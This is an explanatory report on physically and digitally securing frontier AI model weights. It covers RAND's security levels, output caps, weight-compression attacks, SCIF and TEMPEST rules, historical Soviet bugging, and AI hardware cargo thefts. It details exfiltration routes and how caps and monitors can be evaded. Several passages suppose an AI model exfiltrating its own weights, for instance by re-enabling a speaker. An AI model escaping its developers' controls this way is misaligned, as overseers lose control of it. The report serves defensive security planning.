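SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state attackers, and it requires excluding devices rather than searching for them. The weights stay in what RAND calls a protected setup, which may be a single server or a whole data centre with a few defined connections to the outside. Nobody may bring a laptop, phone, USB stick or other digital device into or near it. Engineers also remove any means of communication that the computers inside do not need, such as cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules, antennas and USB ports. They can fill USB ports with epoxy instead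 of removing them. The computers may not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it.

These rules deal mainly with what a computer can send. They do not name microphones, but removing an audio board disconnects any microphone that depends on it, which also prevents anyone from injecting a false voice through that microphone. A hall needs its temperature sensors and leak detectors, so these stay. The rules limit how such sensors may communicate but do not cover what else they might respond to. SL4 also requires both guards and digital security systems on every route to the weights. Cameras and badge readers therefore remain at the doors, and someone has to decide how close they may be to the protected setup.

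SL5 is meant to protect against the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. At this level, engineers must physically disable cameras, speakers, antennas and similar parts. A software setting is no longer enough, because an intruder or AI model that controls the software could switch a speaker back on. Inspectors check every device in the isolated network frequently, for example every week, looking for drill holes, hidden bugs and replaced cables. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone can buy a USB cable with hidden electronics that let an attacker control a computer wirelessly. Nobody, however senior, may work with the system alone.

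Weekly inspection would be a heavy burden in a modern data hall, because an inspector would have to open 18 compute trays, each a working server, to see inside one GB200 rack. An operator with hundreds of racks would probably have to check seals and cables from the outside and open only a sample. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, which is covered by separate rules on secure rooms.

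### Limiting what insiders can do

The danger from insiders was one of the few subjects outside ordinary hacking that the experts agreed on. They thought bribery and extortion would rarely work for the two weakest classes of attacker. They put the chance of success at 60% to 80% for criminal syndicates and most state operations, and at more than 80% for top-priority state operations. They thought only states could feasibly place a trained candidate in a job at the company.

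A foreign agent doesn't have to openly ask an employee to betray the company, which may help explain why these figures look high. RAND points out that recruiters can pretend to work for anyone and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. For example, they can tell someone who thinks AI progress is too fast that the theft would slow it down. Much of the risk also comes from employees who make honest mistakes.

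SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 limits how many people have access and what each can do, and makes the weights difficult to copy even for authorised staff. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

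Nevo's assumption that each employee is 98% trustworthy shows what joint approval is worth. Among 20 people who could each make a copy alone, the chance that at least one would steal the weights is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

If a theft needs two of them to cooperate, the relevant figure is the chance that at least two are willing:

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.06

Requiring a second person therefore reduces the risk from about a third to about 6%. The true risk could be lower than 6%, because two willing thieves may never find each other. It could also be higher, because one recruiter might approach several employees, whose decisions would then not be independent.

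The remaining measures concern staff. At SL3 the company checks every employee's background and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of removing information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 adds a programme comparable to the one that vets US nuclear weapons personnel.

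All of RAND's examples of insiders are people. Background checks have no obvious equivalent for an AI model that tries to remove its own weights, but output limits and the absence of speakers restrict a model as much as they restrict a person at a keyboard.

### The size argument

If weights of size M leave at a rate R, the theft takes a time

t = M / R

The defender can therefore protect a large file by keeping R small. In RAND's example for SL3, researchers may upload any code they like to a server that holds the weights, but the server sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is

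400,000 × 8 / 3,600 ≈ 889 bits per second

The report gives this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it works out to 111 bytes per second, so "bits" appears to be a slip for "bytes". At that rate, about 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year, and one terabyte would take about 285 years.

RAND advises defenders not to assume that a thief must extract the full file. A model often still works well when each parameter is stored in only four bits. Many models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which process each token, so a fraction of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. To allow for this and for future techniques, RAND suggests assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Extracting a one-terabyte model would then take about 29 years, still far longer than a stolen model is likely to stay valuable.

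A slow theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, write the chance that a theft succeeds as

(1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. They assume a p of only 0.1%. A theft that takes a month then escapes notice 97% of the time, while one that takes 29 years escapes less than once in 10,000 attempts. The formula treats every day alike, although a thief who sends less each day may also be harder to detect.

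Side channels remain a concern because decryption keys, unlike model weights, are small enough to leak through them quickly. At 889 bits per second, a 256-bit key would take about a third of a second. The thief would still need the encrypted file, which is as large as the unencrypted one and subject to the same output limit.

A stolen key is most dangerous when an encrypted copy of the weights exists somewhere with weaker protection, such as an old backup. RAND treats such copies as a separate attack vector, and SL3 confines the weights to a few centrally managed locations. A stolen key can also let a thief log in as someone with legitimate access. SL4 therefore requires the decryption key to stay inside protected hardware, once that technology is ready.

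### Percentage caps and fixed caps

At SL3, an output limit is one of several options. A company can instead offer staff only a few reviewed functions that are hard to misuse, or let them work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. SL4 requires the limit on every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world. RAND suggests limiting total output to 5% of the size of the weights per year but says that the threshold needs more research. The limit must be built into the hardware, for example by using a cable with a low maximum data rate that malicious software cannot raise.

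SL5 adds a fixed cap of 50 gigabytes a month on the total data leaving the isolated network by all routes, including drives and paper documents. The only exception is for weights that leave inside specialised hardware designed never to release them. The cap allows 600 gigabytes a year, which is 5% of 12 terabytes, so for models with less than 12 terabytes of weights it is looser than the 5% limit.

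| Size of the weights | 5% a year (SL4) | 50 GB a month (SL5) | Time to remove everything at 5% a year | Time to remove everything at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 50 GB a year | 600 GB a year | 20 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 78 GB a year | 600 GB a year | 20 years | 2.6 years |
| 12 TB | 600 GB a year | 600 GB a year | 20 years | 20 years |
| 24 TB | 1,200 GB a year | 600 GB a year | 20 years | 40 years |

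SL5 as a whole is still stricter than SL4. It keeps the 5% limit on continuous connections, so for a small model most of the 600 gigabytes could leave only on physical media. Several people must approve each such transfer, and each disk or other device may hold no more than 1% of the weights. But a company that adopted the 50-gigabyte figure without the other rules would get much less protection for a one-terabyte model than for a 12-terabyte one.

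The SL3 example has a similar problem. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and limiting the number of accounts, for example to 50. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but 50 researchers, or one intruder controlling all 50 accounts, could remove 600 gigabytes, or 60% of it, in a year. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% a year in the same passage. The limit has to apply to all accounts combined to keep the total that low.

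The experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly interfered with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely disruptive. Who is right probably depends partly on what the computers are for. A researcher who needs test scores and graphs can manage with little output, but a public service cannot.

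On the figures that Brown and colleagues use, a popular chatbot would use up a 5% annual cap in less than an hour and a half. They assume 100 million daily users, each of whom receives about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. The service would therefore send out 3 terabytes a day, while the cap would allow only 180 gigabytes a year, which is 5% of the 3.6 terabytes that the model's weights occupy. The operator could divide the service among many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but 20 such setups could together release the equivalent of a full copy in a year. For SL5, RAND expects public services to depend instead on the specialised hardware, which can return answers to users but cannot output the weights. In 2024 the researchers knew of no existing version of this hardware.

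At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has adopted output limits. When it introduced stricter safeguards alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on the bandwidth out of the computing environments that hold its weights. Like RAND, it reasoned that the size of the weights helps the defender. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

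### Paths that a cap does not cover

An output limit restricts only the paths it applies to. A slow cable does not stop data from leaving as sound from a speaker, by radio from a wireless module left in a server, or on a drive in someone's pocket. SL4 therefore combines the limit with the removal of speakers and antennas and the ban on digital devices.

The SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month formally covers every form of communication, but nobody can meter a channel they do not know about. For sound, radio and other emanations, the cap is a policy rather than a physical limit. The known channels of this kind are slow, but a person can move data out quickly on a drive, so searching people at the door matters more than the monthly cap for preventing that kind of theft.

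SL4 includes two tests for overlooked paths by which data could leave. In one, a program inside the protected setup repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address. In the other, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get data out. The program can find only the network connections it was written to try, so the team would have to find any unexpected path through a peripheral device. SL5 adds defences against side channels, such as noise and time delays on external connections. It also requires the model to take the same time to compute an answer whatever the values of its weights, so that the timing reveals nothing about them.

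### Compression and its countermeasures

In January 2026 Brown and colleagues reported that a thief who is willing to repair a model afterwards can compress its weights much further than normal practice allows, which weakens any defence that relies on their size. The main experiments used small open models, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to frontier models, but it supports RAND's advice to assume an effective size of a tenth or less of the actual size. At a tenth, a 5% cap provides two years of protection instead of 20.

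The study tested three countermeasures that alter the weights. The first trains a model so that its weights are harder to compress. This raised the compressed size of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by only 3% to 10%.

The second changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so pieces copied on different days should not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could reverse the change and easily restore a single layer of the model. Restoring a whole model seemed much harder, so the method might delay a thief but not stop one.

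The researchers considered the third, a forensic watermark, the most promising. The defender hides a short code in a copy's weights that records when and where that copy was in use. Adding the code to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the code remained fully readable after further training of the model. The researchers did not test whether someone who knew about the watermark could remove it. A watermark helps a company recognise a stolen model, find out which data centre lost it and take legal action, but it does not prevent theft.

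Brown and colleagues also recommend that a company limit uploads from its network to what customers need, and compress the model's answers to reduce the amount it has to upload. If the company separates the servers that hold the weights from those that produce images, sound or video, it can tightly limit the connection between them, which then has to carry only the model's compact output. Monitoring should be easier than on an ordinary network because these servers do a single, predictable job, although their workload varies enough to hide some unusual activity.

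The study assumes a thief who has broken into a server and must send the weights over the network. It excludes anyone who can walk up to the machine with a drive, for whom compression makes little difference. Of the three changes to the weights, only the watermark would help much against such a person, because it stays with the weights however they are taken.

### Secrets that are small

Some of an AI company's secrets are too small for their size to protect them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. The report draws on the views of 20 experts and keeps the framework's five classes of attacker. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to such insights.

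An important insight may fit into a few sentences. At the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's SL3 example, copying out a terabyte of weights would take centuries, but a page of 3,000 characters would take only 27 seconds. People can also pass on an insight in conversation, or remember it after glancing at a screen, without using a computer to take it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central principle, meaning that the company divides its knowledge so that few people, and few machines, hold all of it.

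This changes the importance of microphones and cameras. For a thief who wants weights, an overheard conversation is at most a step towards a password or key, but it may contain the whole of a training insight. Stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power and skill to apply it. However, the method can improve every model they build afterwards.

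These device rules apply wherever researchers work and talk, whereas RAND's 2024 rules concentrate on the place where the weights are. There is little to overhear in a server hall where nobody discusses research, though someone who obtains the weights can infer some of the methods behind them. From the third level, staff may not use personal devices for AI research or connect removable drives to systems that hold insights. Inspectors periodically examine the most sensitive devices and sometimes take them apart to look for hidden radios or storage. The company takes measures against surveillance through windows. The fourth level bans outside devices and wireless internet from secure research areas and adds soundproofing, radio shielding and searches for unapproved connected devices.

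The experts again disagreed about the physical measures. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and protection against emanations were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The experts agreed more readily about the risks from people. Their greatest concern was human intelligence, which includes recruiting employees and drawing information out of them, and they also worried about staff who reveal too much at conferences or parties.

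AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase might show restricted research to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it. At the fourth level and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow only assistants that run locally.

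## Commercial audits and government rules for secure rooms

RAND's highest security level would give model weights the physical protection that the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. The government keeps that intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms built to its own rules. Most frontier models run in commercial data centres, which auditors assess against standards meant mainly to keep services running and prevent unauthorised entry. Both the commercial standards and the government rules require locked doors and controlled entry. They differ most on cameras, microphones and other devices that sense or send signals, because foreign spies had repeatedly hidden such devices in American buildings before the current government rules were developed.

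### What commercial auditors check

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 safeguards, 14 of them physical. A company uses its own risk assessment to select safeguards and justifies any it leaves out. An outside body then certifies the company for three years and checks it yearly in between.

Two other standards deal specifically with data centres. The sixth part of ISO/IEC 22237, an international series, covers security systems and was revised in 2024. It divides a building into four protection classes, with stricter entry control in the higher ones. TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, rates data centres from 1 to 4, mainly on how well they keep working when something fails. The current version, TIA-942-C, dates from 2024.

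SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's safeguards, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. FedRAMP High is FedRAMP's strictest set of requirements for cloud services.

| Standard | Doors, guards, cameras and equipment | Microphones, emanations and sensors |
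|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | Secure perimeter, controlled entry, continuous monitoring, protected equipment and cables; the company chooses the means | Nothing specific in the requirements, but some advice in the companion guidance |
| ISO/IEC 22237, part 6 (2024) | Access control and intruder detection for each protection class | Detection of intruders, fire and environmental hazards; no focus on eavesdropping |
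| TIA-942-C (2024) | Locks, access control, cameras and guards, increasing with the rating | Distance from sources of electromagnetic interference; no focus on eavesdropping |
| SOC 2 | Access only for authorised people; the company chooses the means | Nothing specific, beyond detection of environmental hazards if the report covers availability |
| FedRAMP High | Guards or access control systems at entrances, visitor escorts and records, alarms and surveillance equipment | Limits on switching on conference cameras and microphones remotely; no requirement on emanations |

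ISO/IEC 27002, the companion guidance to ISO/IEC 27001, comes closest to addressing the risks that SCIF rules cover. It advises companies to keep unauthorised recording equipment out of secure areas, consider electromagnetic shielding and reduce leaks through emanations. But a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 without following this advice if its risk assessment doesn't identify a need for it.

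FedRAMP High includes SC-15, a control on conferencing equipment that restricts remote activation and requires a visible sign that a device is in use. It omits PE-19, NIST's control on electromagnetic leakage. TIA-942 advises against outside windows in computer rooms because they let in heat and weaken security. Leaving them out also gives some incidental protection against lasers, because a laser outside has no line of sight into the room.

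All five treat sensors as part of the defence. An auditor may check that a smoke detector or door alarm works, but none of the five requires testing how it responds to ultrasound, laser light or radio interference.

### The Great Seal device

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a device that the Soviets could turn on at will and that nobody could detect unless it was in use. An inspection while it was off would therefore have found nothing.

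The United States displayed the carving at the United Nations in 1960, and it became the best-known example of Soviet bugging. Its influence on later searches was mixed. Much of the equipment American teams used to look for bugs in the early 1980s dated from the 1950s. According to Maneki, the government also still believed that the Soviets relied on microphones to eavesdrop on embassies, so an office machine that recorded no sound attracted less suspicion.

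### Project GUNMAN

In August 1983 the NSA learned that an American ally had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in equipment at its embassy. NSA officials reasoned that the Soviets had probably bugged American equipment too. In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a secret plan to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old equipment in the United States.

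The embassy had no central inventory of its equipment. NSA staff got diagrams of the equipment from a few trusted employees, but the diagrams often did not match what suppliers had delivered. The team moved about ten tons of replacements into the building and eleven tons of equipment and sensitive rubbish out. They did this mostly by hand because the Soviets had switched off the lift.

About 25 people then searched the old machines. Many expected to find a bug in the encryption equipment. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil in an electric typewriter, X-rayed the whole machine and found electronics inside a metal bar that looked solid. The device recorded what a secretary typed and sent it by radio to a listening post nearby.

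Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. The NSA could buy only 50 replacements for the embassy's 250 typewriters, so many of the originals were still in Moscow. Inspectors found seven more bugs there and three in the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. The first bugged machine had reached Moscow in 1976, about eight years before the discovery.

There had been clues to the bugging. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out its purpose. That year a technician also X-rayed some typewriters, but only the parts connected to the power supply, where a modification seemed most likely. The bugs of that period ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off during an inspection. They did not let their own staff type classified documents on electric typewriters, a precaution the Americans could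 also have taken.

Nobody could establish how much the Soviets had learned. The FBI tried to trace which offices had used the 16 machines, but the State Department destroyed its records every two years, and the staff responsible for the typewriters changed about as often. A device inventory is therefore also useful after a breach, if someone keeps the old versions.

The discovery led to lasting changes. The State Department established its Bureau of Diplomatic Security in November 1985, and in 1988 it built a facility to inspect and pack equipment for shipment overseas. Congress provided $35 million for embassy security in 1986. The NSA expanded its work on seals and packaging that show signs of tampering, and began to train the people who used them. An NSA chemist's visit to a US Navy ship in 1984 had shown the need for training. The person in charge of encryption keys there had taken all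 of them out of their protective canister, and praised the tamper-evident bags as good for storing fish bait.

### How a SCIF keeps information in

Three documents contain the main rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705 SCIFs* requires the government to accredit every SCIF before anyone uses it. The same office's *ICS 705-1* sets physical and technical standards for the US intelligence agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

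**Walls and sound.** The perimeter includes the floor, the ceiling and every opening for a pipe, duct or cable. Walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, which matters in a data hall because cables and air often pass under a raised floor. In an ordinary SCIF, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but must not be able to understand it. The required sound rating of 45 means reducing sound by roughly 45 decibels, to about 1/30,000 of its power. Conference rooms with amplified sound need a rating of 50.

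These sound rules protect only against people who overhear a conversation by chance. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center explicitly excludes deliberate interception with technical equipment. The ratings cover speech and other audible sounds, so they do not show how well a wall stops ultrasound.

Designers should avoid windows in secure rooms, especially on the ground floor. Any windows that remain must not open and must block sight and sound. Ducts with an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) generally need bars or a grille to keep people from climbing through. Metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section because they can carry electrical signals through the wall.

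Motion sensors and door switches protect the room whenever it is empty. This alarm system must be independent of the fire, smoke and water alarms, and a failed sensor must set off an alarm that continues until someone investigates. If a section of the system raises more than one false alarm in 30 days, technicians must find the cause.

Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock classified material in approved containers when they leave. If the material is left out, the limit is 5 minutes, or 15 if the site has additional layers of security, such as a fenced compound with a guarded gate. An AI hall would resemble a room where material is left out, because staff cannot lock the weights away while the servers are using them.

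Every six months someone tests the motion sensors by walking through the room, four steps at a time. The alarm must sound in at least three of every four trials. This is a good test of whether a sensor detects an intruder, but it uses only the signal that the sensor is supposed to measure, so a sensor could pass and still respond to interference that conceals an intruder. Xiao and colleagues found the same limitation in manufacturers' tests.

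SCIF rules classify portable electronic devices by risk. Calculators and receive-only pagers are low risk, and an official may admit them without further precautions. Devices whose microphones can be physically disabled are generally medium risk, while smartphones, cameras and wireless transmitters are high risk. Inside the United States, an official may admit a medium- or high-risk device only after measures have reduced its risk to low. Outside the country, the rules prohibit personal devices that can record or transmit.

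**Fixed devices.** Telephones must not send sound out of the room when they are not in use. If fire regulations require a loudspeaker for emergency announcements, an amplifier must keep the signal travelling in one direction. Without the amplifier, according to the rules for ships, the loudspeaker can work as a microphone. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe the same weakness.

The accreditation checklist must also identify any environmental, lighting or power controls in the SCIF and all their outside connections, including those for remote monitoring. Staff must account for every communication cable from its point of entry and label it with its exact use. An AI developer could adopt both requirements without rebuilding anything, and would find many connections that a server inventory omits.

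### TEMPEST and its secrets

TEMPEST is the government's name for the study of revealing emanations and the measures against them. Unlike the Moscow typewriters, a computer can leak information through these emanations without a hidden transmitter.

A government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends measures to suit the site. These can include metal foil in the walls, treated windows and isolation of wires and pipes. Signals weaken with distance, so a room in the middle of a large guarded site may need less shielding than one that shares a wall with another company.

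TEMPEST mainly concerns signals that leave a room, but shielding works in both directions. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also recommends shielding where radio interference from outside is a concern. Foil that weakens a computer's emanations would also weaken a radio signal aimed at a sensor's wiring, although interference could still enter along a cable.

The general principles are public, but the threat assessments that reviewers use are classified. Even a statement that links a particular threat level to a SCIF's location normally carries the same classification. Publishing an assessment would show foreign intelligence services which of their methods the United States had discovered and where it thought it was most exposed. Publishing precise limits on emanations could also reveal how faint a signal American specialists believe an eavesdropper can read.

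Because of this secrecy, a private company can buy a shielded room and measure how much radio energy escapes, but it cannot tell from public documents whether that amount is low enough to stop a state from eavesdropping. It has to either build in a generous margin, which may waste money, or get help from the government.

### The same camera under both systems

Suppose an operator mounts a network camera on the wall inside a server hall. The camera shows the door and the first row of racks, and it has a built-in microphone.

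In a commercial audit, the camera would normally count in the operator's favour. It would help to show that the company monitors the room, as ISO/IEC 27001 expects, and could serve as surveillance equipment under FedRAMP High. If the operator had listed the camera as a safeguard, a SOC 2 auditor would test whether it works, who can see the pictures and how long the operator keeps them. The microphone might never come up, although a careful auditor could raise it, citing the ISO guidance.

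Under SCIF rules, the operator would first have to justify having the camera inside at all. The technical specifications describe two ordinary uses for cameras at an entrance:

- A camera that records who enters belongs outside the perimeter, along with all its cables. It must not show classified material through the open door or let a viewer read the codes that people enter.
- A camera that helps staff inside decide whether to open the door must send its pictures to cleared people in the SCIF, preferably over cables that stay inside.

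The camera in the example fits neither description because it watches the racks. As part of the alarm system, it would need protective measures and the accrediting official's approval. Its microphone would be a separate problem because microphones are a restricted technology. The operator would probably have to move the camera outside or replace it with one that has no microphone and no connection beyond the perimeter.

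Removing the camera could be a mistake where model weights are concerned. The fastest way to take a terabyte of data out of a hall is on a drive, and a camera above the racks may provide the only record of a technician removing one. SCIF rules compensate for the lack of cameras by requiring vetting and an escort for everyone without clearance, but vetting does not reveal what a cleared technician does alone. A silent camera that records to a machine inside the perimeter would keep most of the benefit at much less risk. It would still need testing for electromagnetic interference, which made some cameras in the PowerRadio experiments miss a person in plain view.

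### Equipment thefts in 2026

Recent thefts of AI equipment have mostly happened during road transport. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an NBC News investigation that identified about two dozen cargo thefts since 2025. Investigators and people in the industry told NBC that losses since June 2026 exceeded $100 million.

In one case, a driver rammed an unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up in a car park a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. In another, someone rammed the escort of a truck bound for Texas and interfered with the truck's GPS tracker, and a server rack worth $10 million disappeared. The deliberate collisions suggest the thieves knew what the trucks were carrying and when they would pass.

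Thieves do not always have such good information. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one example. Rogelberg's headline puts the industry's hardware losses at $150 million, which is hard to compare with NBC's figure because the two may cover different periods.

The wider statistics suggest that thieves are choosing more valuable cargo. According to TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves*, figures from CargoNet, a company that tracks cargo crime, show that thefts of all kinds rose about 18% in 2025 and losses rose 60%. In a later quarter, TechSpot reported, the number of thefts was 26% lower than a year earlier but the value stolen had more than doubled. The average theft had therefore become more than

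2 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7

times as valuable. These figures cover all cargo, including metals, so AI equipment accounts for only part of the change. Electronics made up 22% of thefts in 2025 by a count from Overhaul, another cargo security company, that Fortune (2026) cites.

None of the reported thefts exposed model weights, and new servers on their way to a building site would not normally contain any. The thefts also do not show that the walls and guards of finished halls are inadequate. If anything, thieves' preference for trucks suggests that trucks are the easier target. Keith Lewis of CargoNet told NBC that stealing such a shipment was much easier than robbing a bank.

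The thefts matter for model weights because a spy with the same access to a shipment could alter a server and let it continue to its destination. The FBI concluded that the Soviets had most likely bugged the Moscow typewriters while Soviet customs held them, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed only half an hour per machine. The Georgia trailer was missing for days, though there is no sign that the thieves wanted anything except goods to sell.

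Before the NSA sent the replacement equipment to Moscow in 1984, staff X-rayed and disassembled every item to record what it should look like. They sealed the equipment in bags that the Soviets could not copy, fastened the crates with specially marked staples and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when anyone opened a door. Two cleared couriers travelled with the cargo. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with it.

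Building a hall to SCIF standards would not by itself protect against tampered equipment. The technical specifications include rules on transporting building materials for SCIFs abroad, but the chapter on construction in the United States has none. Commercial audits can be stricter here, because FedRAMP High includes NIST's controls on tampering and component inspection. An AI developer needs to check equipment when it arrives, whichever standard the building follows.

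### Should an AI hall be a SCIF?

The strongest reason to apply SCIF rules is that they were written for the same attackers. RAND's top security level covers attacks by a state that can spend years on them, and the government's rules reflect decades of experience with such opponents. Foil, sealed openings and continuous walls are also much easier to install during construction than around a running cluster. With thousands of racks going into new buildings, a developer that waits until it needs this protection may have to rebuild.

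Even expensive walls might add only modestly to the total cost of a data hall, because a hall with 100 racks like the one stolen on its way to Texas would hold $1 billion of equipment. Many AI campuses already have fences and guarded gates, which could satisfy the requirement for additional layers and allow lighter walls and a slower alarm response. Full radio shielding would cost more, because every door, pipe and cable is a potential leak and needs maintenance for as long as the building is in use.

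Staffing is a harder problem because uncleared visitors need a cleared escort at all times, and a large hall has a steady flow of technicians from the companies that made its servers, pumps and power supplies. If escorts are scarce, repairs are delayed and expensive chips sit idle. A conventional SCIF avoids much of this problem because it contains offices and a modest number of computers.

Cooling used to be a strong objection and is becoming a weaker one. The flow needed to carry away heat is

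Q = P / (ρ · c · ΔT)

where Q is the volume of air or water per second, P is the heat, ρ is the density of the air or water, c is the heat that a kilogram absorbs per degree, and ΔT is the rise in temperature. A GB200 rack gives off about 120 kilowatts. With a rise of 10 degrees, air cooling would need about 10 cubic metres of air per second. At a typical duct speed of 5 metres per second, that takes an opening of 2 square metres, more than 30 times the size at which SCIF rules require bars. Water would need only about 2.9 litres per second, which fits through a pipe less than 5 centimetres wide.

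Liquid cooling therefore lets a designer replace large ducts with pipes. The fans in the rack still blow warm air into the room, but cooling units inside the perimeter can remove that heat with the same water supply. Older halls that draw in outside air would be much harder to convert.

Government and commercial standards conflict more directly over reliability. SCIF designers should bring electricity in at a single point and, as far as possible, all communication cables through a single opening, so that inspectors have less to watch. The higher TIA-942 ratings for commercial data centres instead call for separate power and cable routes, so that one fire or excavation accident cannot stop the service. An accrediting official can approve exceptions to the SCIF rules, but each additional route is another opening to seal and monitor.

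Some SCIF rules also protect things that an AI hall does not contain. The Great Seal device captured conversations and the typewriter bugs captured documents, which are valuable even in small amounts. Stealing model weights requires far more data. At five keystrokes a second and four bits per keystroke, a typewriter bug would send 20 bits per second and need nearly 20,000 years to transmit Kimi K3. Soundproofing makes more sense in researchers' offices than in the hall. The case for TEMPEST protection is stronger because an encryption key is small enough to leak quickly.

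A developer can therefore judge each rule separately. Restrictions on portable devices, labelled cables, a record of every building system's outside connections and escorts for visitors would be worth adopting in any hall with frontier weights, because they address realistic ways to remove the weights or tamper with the machines that hold them. Shielding and full SCIF construction are easier to justify for a small area that holds the weights and keys than for an entire campus. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise proposes only a subset of the government's rules and suggests that AI data centres may need an updated version.

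A company can follow every published rule and still not have a SCIF, because the government must accredit the room. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to sell rooms "built to SCIF standards" may not be accurate. After accreditation, officials may leave up to five years between reviews, though the facility's own security officer inspects it every year. Outside auditors visit a commercial operator with an ISO certificate more often than that, but they are unlikely to X-ray equipment for hidden implants.

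## The 2026 draft standard for Security Level 5

RAND's 2024 description of Security Level 5 gave recommendations but no specifications that a builder could follow. The SL5 Task Force began to supply specifications in March 2026 with version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres and bars cameras and microphones from every room with network access to the weights. It covers the other sensors in those rooms in much less detail, and it postpones measures specifically against an AI model that tries to exfiltrate its own weights.

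### A first draft for slow projects

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the task force. They wrote the draft with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and a colleague listed only as Guy. The project belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and its participants come from AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) put the number of participants at about 40. By March 2026 the technical group alone had 100 members. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

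The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. A company at that stage cannot build shielded rooms or get a chip redesigned in six months. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

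The draft standard is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company gets much of the value of its best model from internal work, which can continue without a connection to the outside world. A public chatbot needs that connection, and in the 2025 talk Thiergart listed whether models could answer queries at all under SL5 as an unsolved problem.

The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of safeguards, meaning it adds guidance to existing controls and fills in blanks that NIST leaves to each organisation. For instance, one NIST control requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of a protected room. The overlay is only partial, and the task force plans to build the complete version on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle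 secret information.

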